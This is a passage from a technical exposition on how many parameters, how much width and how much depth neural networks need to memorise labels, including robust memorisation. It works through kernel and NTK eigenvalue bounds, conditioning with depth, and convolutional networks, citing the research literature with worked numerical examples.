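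Larger balls are more likely to cross the edges of cells, so the network processes the data in groups and shifts the grid for each group until all of that group's balls lie inside cells. A random shift leaves a given ball crossing an edge with probability of order ρ√d, up to logarithms, so a group can contain about 1/(ρ√d) points. Memorising a group of s points takes about √s parameters. The N/s groups therefore take about N/√s parameters in total, which gives the middle row of the table. In this range, a ReLU network may still give the wrong output on an arbitrarily small part of each ball, because its output cannot jump at the edge of a cell. Adding threshold neurons removes this error.

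In the last range, projecting to so few dimensions would make the balls overlap, so the network keeps about ρ²d dimensions. Each point then needs a few layers of that width, with about (ρ²d)² parameters.

Depth cannot make up for a first layer that is too narrow. Kim and colleagues prove this with a data set consisting of the origin, with one label, and the d unit vectors along the axes, with another. The outputs of a first layer with m neurons don't change when the input moves perpendicular to all m weight vectors. These movements form a subspace of dimension at least d − m. The squared distances from the unit vectors to this subspace add up to at most m, so at least one unit vector is within √(m/d) of it. If this distance is less than ρ, the ball around that vector and the ball around the origin contain points with identical first-layer outputs, and no later layer can give them different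 labels. So m must be at least ρ²d. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 1/2, the first layer needs at least 768 neurons.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) show in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that when a network's width k is smaller than d, the guaranteed radius shrinks like N^(−2/k), however deep the network is. To keep the radius independent of N, the width must therefore grow like log N, which is also sufficient for small enough balls. The constant-width networks of Park and colleagues and of Vardi and colleagues therefore cannot maintain a fixed radius as N grows. For width 12, however, the constants are so large that the theorem imposes no restriction until N exceeds about 10²².

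Kim and colleagues' lower bound on the number of parameters is

P ≳ (ρ² min{N, d} + 1)d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d}√N.

The first term comes from the width of the first layer and the second from the VC dimension. For a million points in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds compare as follows.

| ρ | Parameters required | Parameters known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 | 1,100 |
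| 10⁻⁵ | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,100 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 3,800 | 625 million |
| 0.9 | 10,500 | 6.6 billion |

The bounds match for very small balls, where robustness requires almost no extra parameters. For large balls, they differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so it remains open whether deep networks with unlimited precision can be robust at these radii with far fewer than N parameters.

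Limited precision narrows this gap. Kim and colleagues show that an architecture that robustly memorises every set of N points must shatter some set of order N/(1 − ρ²) points, up to a maximum of order Nd. With P parameters of b bits each, the total number of bits, Pb, must be at least that large. At ρ = 0.5, this adds a third to the ordinary requirement of N bits. Close to ρ = 1, the requirement approaches Nd bits, or about six million 16-bit weights in this example, again ignoring constants.

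## What does the kernel matrix say about which labels can be fitted?

The bounds so far cover whole classes of data sets. For one data set and one setting of the hidden layers, the N×N kernel matrix determines which labels the output layer can fit and how large its weights must be. A similar matrix, built from gradients, applies to a whole network whose weights stay close to their starting values. Such a network can fit at most P arbitrary labels, however deep it is, so it cannot use bit extraction to fit more labels than it has parameters.

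### Fitting labels with the output layer alone

The outputs of the last hidden layer at a training point form a list of numbers, the point's feature vector. The output layer computes a weighted sum of these features, and its bias is the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. Let Φ be the matrix with the N feature vectors as its rows. Output weights a fit the labels y if Φa = y. The kernel matrix is

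K = ΦΦᵀ,

so its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the feature vectors of points i and j.

The output layer can fit every labelling if and only if K is invertible. If K is invertible, the weights a = ΦᵀK⁻¹y give Φa = y for any y. If it is not, some nonzero vector c satisfies Kc = 0, so cᵀKc = 0. Since cᵀKc is the squared length of the sum of the feature vectors weighted by the entries of c, that sum is zero. The outputs weighted by the same entries therefore sum to zero for any choice of a, so the layer cannot fit labels y with cᵀy ≠ 0.

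K can be invertible only if there are at least N features. When there are more, many choices of a fit the same labels. The choice ΦᵀK⁻¹y is the shortest, because any other differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every feature vector. Its squared length is yᵀK⁻¹y. An eigenvector of K is a list v that K only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue. In terms of eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N of length one,

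yᵀK⁻¹y = (v₁·y)²/λ₁ + … + (v_N·y)²/λ_N ≤ ‖y‖²/λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

Suppose two points have feature vectors of length one with inner product ρ. K has the eigenvalue 1 + ρ for equal labels and 1 − ρ for opposite labels. The shortest weight vector that fits the labels +1 and −1 has squared length 2/(1 − ρ), which is 2 if the feature vectors are perpendicular and 200 if ρ = 0.99. It has to be this long because the output must change by 2 between feature vectors that are only √(2 − 2ρ) apart. For equal labels, the squared length is 2/(1 + ρ), or about 1 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 the feature vectors coincide, K is singular, and only equal labels can be fitted.

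The output weights in the earlier network for the corners of a square had a squared length of 140. The eigenvalues of the matrix of neuron outputs gave no valid bound on this value. The kernel matrix is symmetric, so its smallest eigenvalue, about 0.0034, does give one. For these labels, the squared length can be at most about 593.

### The speed of gradient descent

The same eigenvalues determine how fast gradient descent fits the labels. If u is the list of current outputs, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to the output weights is Φᵀ(u − y). One step of size η therefore changes the outputs by −ηK(u − y), which multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The step size must stay below 2/λ_max, or the error along the top eigenvector grows. The slowest part of the labels therefore takes on the order of λ_max/λ_min steps to fit. This ratio is the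 condition number of K.

The table shows this for the two points, with outputs starting at zero and η = 1/2. It lists the number of steps until the error falls below 1% of its starting value.

| ρ | Squared length for +1, −1 | Steps | Squared length for +1, +1 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 90 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 919 | 1.01 | 1 |

When each label is set to ±1 by a coin toss, the average of (vᵢ·y)² is 1 for every eigenvector, so the average squared length of the weights is the sum of all the 1/λᵢ. A few small eigenvalues can account for most of this sum.

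### Gradients as features

Training usually changes the hidden layers as well. If all the parameters change by a small vector Δ, the N outputs change by approximately JΔ, where J is the N×P matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For small changes, the network therefore behaves like an output layer whose features are these gradients. The kernel matrix of these features, K = JJᵀ, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) matrix.

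The gradient with respect to the output weights is the feature vector of the last hidden layer. The NTK matrix is therefore the earlier kernel matrix plus a kernel matrix for each other layer. Adding these matrices cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue and may make K invertible when the last hidden layer alone is too narrow.

Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in 2018. They showed that when the layers become infinitely wide, the NTK matrix tends to a fixed limit and stays there throughout training (as recounted in Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2023, *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*). The calculation with constant eigenvalues then describes the whole network. Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights move so little that this approximation holds.

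Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this limit to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had observed. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and only the hidden weights are trainable. For inputs of length one, the entries of the limiting matrix are

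Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ))/2π.

If the layer is wide enough and starts from small random weights, the error after k steps is close to the square root of the sum of (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ(vᵢ·y)².

Arora and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for two classes of images from CIFAR and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels had nearly equal components along all of them. Training was slower with random labels, and slowest when the labels followed the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The weights travel a total distance of about √(yᵀK⁻¹y), so random labels also require larger weight changes.

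This limiting matrix is invertible as long as no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs with inner product 0.99, its smallest eigenvalue is 0.027. The matrix of raw inner products, halved to give it the same diagonal, has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.005. For two inputs at a small angle θ, the ReLU kernel's smallest eigenvalue is about θ/(2π), so it shrinks in proportion to the distance between the points, whereas the smallest eigenvalue for raw inner products shrinks with the square of that distance.

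However, the theorem's conditions on the width and the starting weights together require the number of neurons to grow at least as fast as N⁸. For 1,000 points, that is 10²⁴ neurons before counting other factors.

### At most P labels

J has P columns, so the rank of JJᵀ is at most P. If there are more points than parameters, the NTK matrix is singular at every setting of the weights and every depth. As long as the linear approximation holds, the network then cannot fit some lists of real labels.

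It cannot fit every binary labelling either, for much the same reason as with polynomial activation functions. Some weighted sum of the outputs keeps its starting value however the parameters change, which rules out at least one combination of signs.

Yet bit extraction can fit N binary labels with about √N parameters. It avoids the limit because its outputs are far from linear in the weights. In the example with the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, a single weight stores all four labels as a fraction. This weight supplies one column of J, so it can add at most one to the rank, but its sixteen possible values produce all sixteen labellings of four points. As the weight moves between two of these values, the outputs pass through flat and steep stretches, and no single linear approximation is accurate across all of them.

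For exact real labels, the limit of P points applies however far the weights move, and the rank of J can make it slightly stricter. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) identifies the largest rank of J with the network's "functional dimension", the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. In a ReLU network, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output, so each hidden neuron reduces the possible rank by one. With one input and a width of 100, a network of 100 hidden layers has 1,000,201 parameters but a rank of at most 990,201. Fitting a million real labels exactly therefore requires at least 101 hidden layers, one more than the parameter count alone would require.

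A network that can fit every list of real-valued labels must have an invertible NTK matrix K at some setting of its weights, because otherwise its possible outputs on the training inputs would have zero volume. Conversely, if K is invertible at some setting, a network of twice the width can fit any such labels y as closely as desired. The wider network contains two copies of the original at that setting, with opposite output weights so that their outputs cancel. For small enough ε, a small change to one copy produces the outputs εy, up to an error that is much smaller still. Multiplying the output weights by 1/ε then gives a close fit to y.

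### How few parameters make the matrix invertible

The rank limit requires at least N parameters, and for random data the known sufficient numbers come close to this. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, study one hidden layer of m neurons in the linear approximation, with only the md hidden weights trainable. The inputs are independent and uniform on a sphere, and N grows like a power of d, avoiding values close to whole powers above the first. An invertible K requires md ≥ N. They prove that with high probability it is enough to have

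md/(log md)ᶜ ≥ N

for some constant c. By pairing neurons as above, 2m neurons can then fit any real labels to any accuracy.

The proof also gives the value of λ_min. Each entry of the infinite-width matrix is a function of the inner product of two inputs. When the inputs are scaled to length 1, the inner products of different inputs are typically about 1/√d, so their higher powers are almost zero. On the diagonal, the inner product and all its powers equal 1. The high-degree part of the function therefore adds roughly a constant multiple of the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by that constant. For ReLU neurons and N between about d and d², λ_min is close to 1/4, while the diagonal entries are about 1/2.

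In simulations with 20-dimensional inputs, Montanari and Zhong found that K abruptly became invertible when md passed N, and the training error dropped to zero at the same point. The logarithmic factor may therefore be an artefact of the proof. They also mention that a constant number of neurons with a saw-like activation function can fit almost any data set to a fixed accuracy, but they call such constructions fragile.

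*When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves an exact version for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. For inputs from any continuous distribution, a network with one hidden layer of 2N/d neurons can fit any labels exactly, with hidden weights arbitrarily close to a suitable random start. The result does not cover ReLU, for which Bubeck and colleagues' slabs use about 4N/d neurons.

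Deep networks are harder to analyse. One approach is to make every layer so wide that the NTK matrix comes close to its infinite-width limit, but the convergence rates then available required widths of order N⁴. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) reduces the requirement to a single layer of about N neurons, up to logarithmic factors. This layer can be anywhere in the network, and the widths of the others need to grow only like powers of log N.

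The theorem assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a distribution on which smooth functions are nearly constant, much as in the law of robustness. It covers ReLU networks and shows that, under the usual random initialisations, λ_min has the same order as its upper limit. It requires about N neurons in one layer because the proof uses the kernel matrix of that layer's outputs, and the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the layer's width.

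Bombari and colleagues avoid this restriction by using the gradients for the weights between the last two hidden layers. The gradient for each weight is the output of the neuron it leaves multiplied by how strongly the neuron it enters affects the final output. If both layers have n neurons, each row of J contains all n² products of these two sets of n numbers. About √N neurons per layer therefore provide N columns, enough for a rank of N. They prove that these columns make λ_min large, of the order of the number of weights between the two layers.

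The theorem requires that the activation function is smooth, the inputs satisfy the same concentration property, and each layer is at most a constant factor wider than the one before it. The last condition ties the width to the input dimension d, so the number of points N can be at most about d². CIFAR-10 is well within this limit, since its d² is about 9.4 million, but a million points in ten dimensions are far outside it. The number of weights between the last two hidden layers must also grow faster than N log⁸N. For a million points, log⁸N is about 1.3 billion, so the theorem gives a growth rate but not a usable network size. In an experiment with ReLU networks and Gaussian data, the final training loss nevertheless fell from 1 to 0 once the widths reached the order of √N.

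Low-dimensional data can have a much smaller λ_min. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) assumes only that the inputs lie on a sphere and that each is at least δ away from every other input and from that other input's mirror image through the centre. For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, it shows that λ_min is at least of order δ²/d³, up to logarithmic factors, and at most of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs. About Nd³/δ² neurons are enough for these bounds to hold.

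For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, λ_min lies between N^(−4/(d−1)) and N^(−2/(d−1)), again up to logarithmic factors. With a million points in ten dimensions, these bounds are about 0.002 and 0.05. At the lower bound, the theorem requires about 460 million parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants. To keep λ_min from shrinking as N grows, d must grow at least as fast as log N. The matrix remains invertible in low dimensions, but some labellings require large weights and many training steps.

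### Close to the threshold

A matrix that is only just invertible can still have tiny eigenvalues. By random matrix theory, if the entries of the feature vectors are independent random numbers with variance one, nearly all eigenvalues of K/P lie between (1 − √(N/P))² and (1 + √(N/P))² for large N. With P = N, the lower end is zero. With P = 4N, the range is 0.25 to 2.25, which gives a condition number of 9, and with P = 100N it is 0.81 to 1.21.

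Gradients are not independent random numbers, but Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, derive the kernel matrix's eigenvalue distribution for networks with one hidden layer when N and P are of the same order. They assume random inputs with independent coordinates. The result combines the distribution for independent features with one that depends on the activation function and the output weights. It describes the bulk of the eigenvalues and would not change if a handful were much smaller, so it gives no lower bound on λ_min.

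### When the weights move

An invertible K at the start does not guarantee that training will succeed, because K changes as the weights move. The squared length of the gradient is (u − y)ᵀK(u − y), which Nguyen and colleagues use in the form

‖gradient‖² ≥ 2λ_min × loss,

where the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent therefore cannot come to rest before it fits the labels, unless it reaches weights at which K is singular. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that narrow networks can drift to such points and stop there with a high loss. They instead train under a constraint that keeps the hidden weights near the start. In their experiments this fitted narrow networks much better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent did.

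Bombari and colleagues prove that gradient descent can fit any real-valued labels of ordinary size in a network with about N parameters, but they choose the initialisation so that the weights hardly need to move. The network starts with an output of zero, and they increase the variance of its output weights by a factor of d³N². For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, this makes the output weights about 8.5 billion times larger.

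Guarantees with more conventional starting weights still require huge networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a proof of convergence under lazy training, checked by computer in the proof language Lean. For the paper's small examples, the theorem requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons. Refining one step of the proof reduces the width needed for that step by a factor of 36 to 121, but the full theorem still requires far more neurons than is practical.

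The matrix can also stay well conditioned when the weights move further. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, study deep networks with smooth activation functions, trained with random noise and a gentle pull on the weights towards zero. They sharpen an existing lower bound on λ_min at the random start, for widths of about N up to logarithmic factors. They then show that, with a suitable amount of noise, an event that is extremely unlikely at the start, such as K being badly conditioned, remains unlikely at every later time. In their experiments J changed noticeably during training, so the weights had left the lazy regime.

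With the noise, the guarantee for deep networks stops at a small positive loss and requires widths of order N² or more. With one hidden layer, the loss goes to zero if the noise eventually stops. The noise takes the network out of the lazy regime but does not remove the rank limit on K, which is singular whenever N exceeds P, so the method cannot explain how a network might learn to store more labels than it has parameters.

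All these theorems on deep networks with finite widths treat depth as a constant, so they do not show whether adding layers raises or lowers the condition number. For infinitely wide networks, *MLPs at the EOC* (2025) gives explicit bounds on the eigenvalues as the number of layers grows.

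## What depth does the conditioning of the kernel matrix call for?

Adding random layers can bring the condition number of the kernel matrix close to 1 or make it grow without limit, depending mainly on whether the activation function averages to zero. With a zero average, a depth of order log N is enough for fast training, although most networks can fit their labels with far fewer layers. A large condition number can also make depth necessary, but only if the network receives the labels as input and has to compute the fit itself.

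### How random layers separate the inputs

Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, study infinitely wide networks with random Gaussian weights. All inputs have length one, and every two of them satisfy

|xᵢ·xⱼ| ≤ 1 − δ.

The condition keeps each input at least √(2δ) away from every other input and from that other input's mirror image through the origin, so δ itself is not a distance.

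The activation function must have mean 0 and variance 1 when its input is a standard Gaussian. Any common function can be shifted and rescaled to meet this condition. ReLU, for instance, becomes (max(0, t) − 0.399)/0.584.

Every feature vector then has length one after each layer. If two inputs to a layer have inner product ρ, their outputs have inner product f(ρ), which is the average of σ(X)σ(X′) over standard Gaussians X and X′ with correlation ρ. This function is a power series

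f(ρ) = a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + …

whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. There is no constant term, because that would be the square of the activation function's mean. Agarwal and colleagues call μ = 1 − a₁² the coefficient of non-linearity. It is the share of the activation function's variance that no straight line can account for, so it is 0 for a linear function and about 0.267 for ReLU.

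For ρ between 0 and 1, the higher powers of ρ are at most ρ², so

f(ρ) ≤ (1 − μ)ρ + μρ² = ρ(1 − μ(1 − ρ)).

Each layer therefore moves the inner product towards 0. While ρ is above 1/2, the gap 1 − ρ grows by a factor of at least 1 + μ/2 per layer. Once ρ is below 1/2, each layer multiplies it by at most 1 − μ/2. Negative inner products obey the same limits in absolute value. The first stage takes at most

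L₀ = ⌈log(1/(2δ)) / log(1 + μ/2)⌉

layers. Theorem 3 of the paper combines the two stages. After L layers, every off-diagonal entry of the last hidden layer's kernel matrix K satisfies

|Kᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 − δ(1 + μ/2)ᴸ if L ≤ L₀,
|Kᵢⱼ| ≤ ½(1 − μ/2)^(L − L₀) if L > L₀.

### From inner products to the condition number

Gershgorin's circle theorem turns this into a bound on the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The diagonal entries of K are all 1. If no other entry exceeds b in absolute value, all eigenvalues lie between 1 − (N − 1)b and 1 + (N − 1)b, so

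condition number ≤ (1 + (N − 1)b) / (1 − (N − 1)b),

provided that (N − 1)b is below 1. When it is at most 1/2, the condition number is at most 3. By Theorem 3, this takes at most

L₁ = L₀ + ⌈log N / (−log(1 − μ/2))⌉

layers, which is of order log(N/δ)/μ. For greater depths, the condition number is at most 1 + 2(1 − μ/2)^(L − L₁). Agarwal and colleagues print this bound with an additional factor N in the second term, but their own proof gives it without that factor, because L₁ already allows for the number of points.

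For 10,000 points with δ = 0.01 and normalised ReLU, the first stage takes 32 layers and the second 65, so 97 layers guarantee a condition number of at most 3. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on the output layer then at least halves the error at every step, so seven steps reduce it to less than 1% of its initial value.

The theorem uses only the first coefficient of f. We get smaller depths if we apply f itself repeatedly to the worst allowed inner product, 0.99, and then use Gershgorin's theorem. The table compares the two calculations for several activation functions, each shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

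| Activation function | μ | Layers by Theorem 3 | Layers by applying f |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.267 | 97 | 47 |
| Threshold | 0.363 | 70 | 24 |
| Exponential | 0.418 | 61 | 29 |
| Square | 1 | 24 | 10 |

Because of the logarithms, more points or a smaller δ require only moderately more depth. For ReLU, Theorem 3 gives 129 layers for a million points with the same δ, and 170 layers for 10,000 points with δ = 10⁻⁶.

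### One layer is usually enough for a fit

These depths are sufficient for fast fitting, but networks can fit the labels without them. A single wide layer of ReLU neurons already gives an invertible kernel matrix if no two inputs are parallel. The reason is much the same as for Montanari and Zhong's random inputs. At high powers k, the matrices in the series with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)ᵏ are close to the identity. No other term has a negative eigenvalue, so every eigenvalue of the sum is positive.

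In the example with 10,000 points, Gershgorin's theorem gives positive eigenvalues for each term from k = 917 onwards. Together these terms guarantee that the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the condition number after one layer is at most about 2.6 billion. With 97 layers it is at most 3. The extra layers can reduce the size of the output weights and the number of training steps, but the shallow network can fit the same labels.

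How well a single layer conditions the kernel matrix depends on the smoothness of the activation function. Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal examined this effect for shallow networks in 2020. The difference is largest for low-dimensional data. For 101 evenly spaced points on a circle, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are waves around the circle with up to 50 periods, and a power ρᵏ contains only waves with at most k periods. Because ReLU has a bend, the coefficients of its even powers fall slowly, in proportion to k^(−5/2), and the condition number after one layer is about 31 million. The exponential function is smooth, so its coefficients fall like 1/k! and the condition number is about 2 × 10⁷⁹. With a condition number that large, gradient descent would never fit some labellings in practice.

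Depth removes this difficulty. For these points δ is about 0.0005, and Theorem 3 guarantees a condition number of at most 3 after 57 layers of normalised exponential neurons. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that inner products converge exponentially fast with depth, but for a smaller class of activation functions and only for inputs of length one. Agarwal and colleagues extend their own result to inputs of other lengths for some activation functions, such as tanh.

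Polynomial activation functions are an exception, because their limited degree can make depth necessary to fit the labels at all. With squaring neurons, the kernel matrix of these 101 points can be invertible only if the network has at least seven layers.

### Finite networks

If training changes all the layers, the relevant matrix is the NTK matrix. Agarwal and colleagues show that its off-diagonal entries also shrink exponentially relative to the diagonal ones, but at about half the rate. In the ReLU example, 203 layers guarantee a condition number of at most 3. The entries themselves grow with depth, because each layer of normalised ReLU neurons multiplies the squared length of a small change's effect by about 1.47. After 203 layers, the diagonal entries are about 2 × 10³⁴, so the step size has to be of order 10⁻³⁴.

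Layers in real networks also have finite width, so their inner products vary randomly around these limits. The guarantee for training the output layer applies to suitably bounded activation functions, and the width it requires includes a factor of (4C)^(L+1), where C depends on the function. This factor grows only as a power of N/δ, because L is logarithmic in N/δ, but even with C = 1 it is about 10⁵⁹ for 97 layers.

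Agarwal and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 32 layers of 3,000 neurons each on CIFAR-10, using a normalised version of ReLU that bends at about −1.6 instead of 0. These networks needed small learning rates, of order 10⁻⁵. They trained faster than networks with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a group of training examples.

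The theorem does not explain this speed. Moving the bend so far to the left makes the function almost linear over most of its typical inputs, and μ falls to about 0.016. For 10,000 points with δ = 0.01, Theorem 3 would then require about 1,700 layers. The inner products between test inputs did fall during training, but the theorem applies to random weights and does not cover how training changes them.

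### Activation functions that do not average to zero

Without the shift, depth can have the opposite effect. Networks in practice usually apply ReLU without centring it and use He initialisation, which scales the weights so that feature vectors keep their length on average. The mean of the activation function then adds a constant term of 1/π to the series for f. Even perpendicular inputs therefore have an inner product of 0.318 after one layer, and the inner products of all pairs drift towards 1 as depth increases.

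For 10,000 mutually perpendicular inputs, the kernel matrix before the first layer is the identity, with a condition number of 1. Uncentred ReLU changes it as follows.

| Layers | Inner product of each pair | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 4,670 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 68,000 |
| 97 | 0.996 | 2.6 million |

With normalised ReLU, the inner products would stay at 0 and the condition number at 1.

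Theorem 11 in the same paper covers every activation function that is not a straight line and has a mean square of 1. As depth grows, the inner product of every pair of points tends to the same limit between 0 and 1. If the limit is below 1, the inner products approach it exponentially fast, and the condition number stays bounded for a fixed number of points. For uncentred ReLU the limit is 1, and the gap between the inner products and 1 shrinks roughly like 44/L². The largest eigenvalue approaches N while the others shrink with the gap, so the condition number grows roughly like NL²/44. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz observed this quadratic growth numerically in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

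Training all the layers avoids the growth. For uncentred ReLU with He initialisation, Xiao and colleagues calculate that the condition number of the NTK matrix tends to (N + 3)/3. For 10,000 points this is about 3,334, which is much worse than 3 but does not increase with further layers.

The spread of the random weights also affects the conditioning. Xiao and colleagues analyse mainly S-shaped activation functions and distinguish two phases by χ, the factor by which a layer multiplies a small squared distance between feature vectors. If χ is below 1, the network is in the "ordered" phase, where different inputs become more alike with depth and the condition number of the NTK matrix grows exponentially. If χ is above 1, the network is in the "chaotic" phase, where even similar inputs become less alike with depth and the condition number tends to 1. Networks with normalised activation functions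 are in the chaotic phase, and for ReLU χ is the factor of 1.47 above.

This good conditioning comes with worse predictions on new data. In the chaotic phase, a new input has almost nothing in common with any training input after enough layers, so the trained network's average output on the new input tends to zero. For normalised ReLU, the formula of Xiao and colleagues implies that each further layer roughly halves this output. They also trained convolutional networks, a common type for images, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted all its training labels but classified only about 10% of new images correctly, the same as guessing among ten classes.

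Agarwal and colleagues prove that a deep random network with a trained output layer can fit its training data exactly and still predict well. But the error bound shrinks only if the weights of the best possible output layer grow more slowly than √N. The depth in that theorem increases with N, so the best output layer also changes with N, and its weights may grow too fast.

### Networks that have to compute the fit

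So far the condition number has affected the speed of training, and the weights could take whatever values training produced. A neural process instead receives N labelled points as input and predicts the label at a new location without changing its weights. Training on many data sets has already fixed those weights, so the network's layers have to fit the N points.

Suppose the prediction should be that of a Gaussian process, a standard method of statistical interpolation. For a chosen kernel k, it is

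k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y,

where K is the kernel matrix of the N given points, y lists their labels, and k(x) lists the kernel values between them and the new location x. At each given point, this formula returns the given label. To use it, the network must in effect invert K.

Young (2026), in *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes*, studies how many layers this takes in a transformer neural process. Each of its self-attention layers adds to every point's representation a weighted sum of the representations of all the points. Young's Theorem 15 states that for some sets of points whose kernel matrix has condition number κ, computing K⁻¹y to within ε requires

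L ≥ (√κ/4) log(c/ε)

layers, where c is a constant. The required depth thus grows with the square root of the condition number, although Young's discussion at one point calls the growth logarithmic. By this formula, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about six layers if κ is 100, 58 if it is 10,000 and 576 if it is a million.

The square root comes from approximating 1/λ by polynomials. In the simplest case, the attention weights equal the entries of K, and a layer multiplies the list of representations by I + αK for some number α. After L layers, the network has multiplied it by a polynomial of degree L in K. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the inverse multiplies by 1/λ, so the polynomial has to be close to 1/λ everywhere between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Raising the degree by one reduces the best possible error only by a factor of

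(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1),

which is 0.98 for κ = 10,000. Attention weights may also depend on the labels. Young deals with this by looking at how the output responds to very small labels, and finds a polynomial of degree at most 2L.

Chebyshev iteration, a classical method for solving linear equations, reaches the same rate. It keeps an estimate of K⁻¹y together with the remaining error, and each step multiplies the error by I − aK for a well-chosen number a. A depth of order √κ log(1/ε) is then enough, whereas plain gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to κ. With the weights given in Young's proposition, the product of these factors is the shrinking error, not K⁻¹ as the proposition states, so a network also has to add up the estimate in separate coordinates.

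The proof of the lower bound covers fewer networks than the theorem's wording suggests, because it assumes that the attention matrix equals the kernel matrix and treats the other factors in the polynomial as constant while the points vary. In general, these factors can depend on the points. The matrices in the proof differ in a single eigenvalue, so a network that could compute the reciprocal of this eigenvalue from the points' positions would not need a high-degree polynomial.

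No such bound can hold for networks with unrestricted encoders and decoders. Young cites a theorem on functions of sets which implies that if a network encodes each of a fixed number of points in enough detail and adds up the encodings, it can compute any continuous function of the set from the sum. This requires no self-attention layers, though the encoding may have to be very large and the final function very complicated.

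Young's own results on convolutional neural processes also show how much the required depth depends on what a layer can do. If the points form a regular grid that wraps around at the edges, one convolutional layer can invert the kernel matrix exactly, whatever its condition number. Its filter must span the whole grid to rescale each frequency separately. With filters that cover only p grid points, the required depth is again at least of order √κ log(1/ε)/p.

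*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of layers for a narrower model, a transformer with a restricted form of linear attention that performs linear regression on examples supplied as input. Both bounds grow like √κ, where κ is the largest condition number allowed, so a hundredfold increase in κ requires about ten times as many layers.

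## Do the same limits hold for convolutional networks and transformers?

The same limits mostly hold for convolutional networks and transformers. Both apply the same weights at many places in an input, so they need far fewer parameters to process a large input. But storing N arbitrary labels still takes about as many parameters as in a fully connected network. Some of these networks also treat certain inputs as identical, and making them larger does not let them give those inputs different labels.

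### Counting shared weights

A convolutional layer divides an image into patches, usually small overlapping squares of pixels, and applies the same list of weights, called a filter, to every patch. With T filters and Q patches, the layer has TQ neurons but only T lists of weights. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 26 × 26 = 676 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so 89 filters give 60,164 neurons that share 801 weights.

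The main lower bounds for fully connected networks also hold for convolutional networks and transformers, because they depend on the number of distinct parameters. Memorising N binary labels still takes at least N bits in total, and fitting N real labels still takes at least N parameters. In the layer-by-layer count of sign patterns, the extra neurons that share weights add polynomials but no variables, so binary labels still require PL ≳ N up to logarithmic factors.

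### A layer as wide as the data set

Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, prove that a convolutional network can fit any real labels for N training examples if its last hidden layer has at least N neurons, because some choice of hidden weights then makes that layer's kernel matrix invertible. With sigmoid neurons, almost every choice works. Suitable weights also exist for ReLU neurons, but a larger share of choices fail because large negative biases switch all the neurons off.

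With one hidden layer, such a network has one bias and one output weight per neuron, plus the filter weights. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the 89 filters above give 121,129 parameters, whereas a fully connected layer of 60,000 neurons gives about 47 million. Sharing removes nearly all the input weights but leaves about two parameters per training point. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' network with 2N + d parameters saves input weights in the same way, since all its neurons use the same ones.

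The theorem assumes that no patch of one training image equals any patch of another. Real images easily break this condition, for instance if two of them have a blank corner, so Nguyen and Hein added slight noise to the MNIST images in their experiment. The experiment shows that a width of N is not always necessary. A deep network with 30 filters, and so 20,280 neurons in its widest layer, fitted all 60,000 true labels, though arbitrary labels may need a wider network.

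### Images that differ only by a shift

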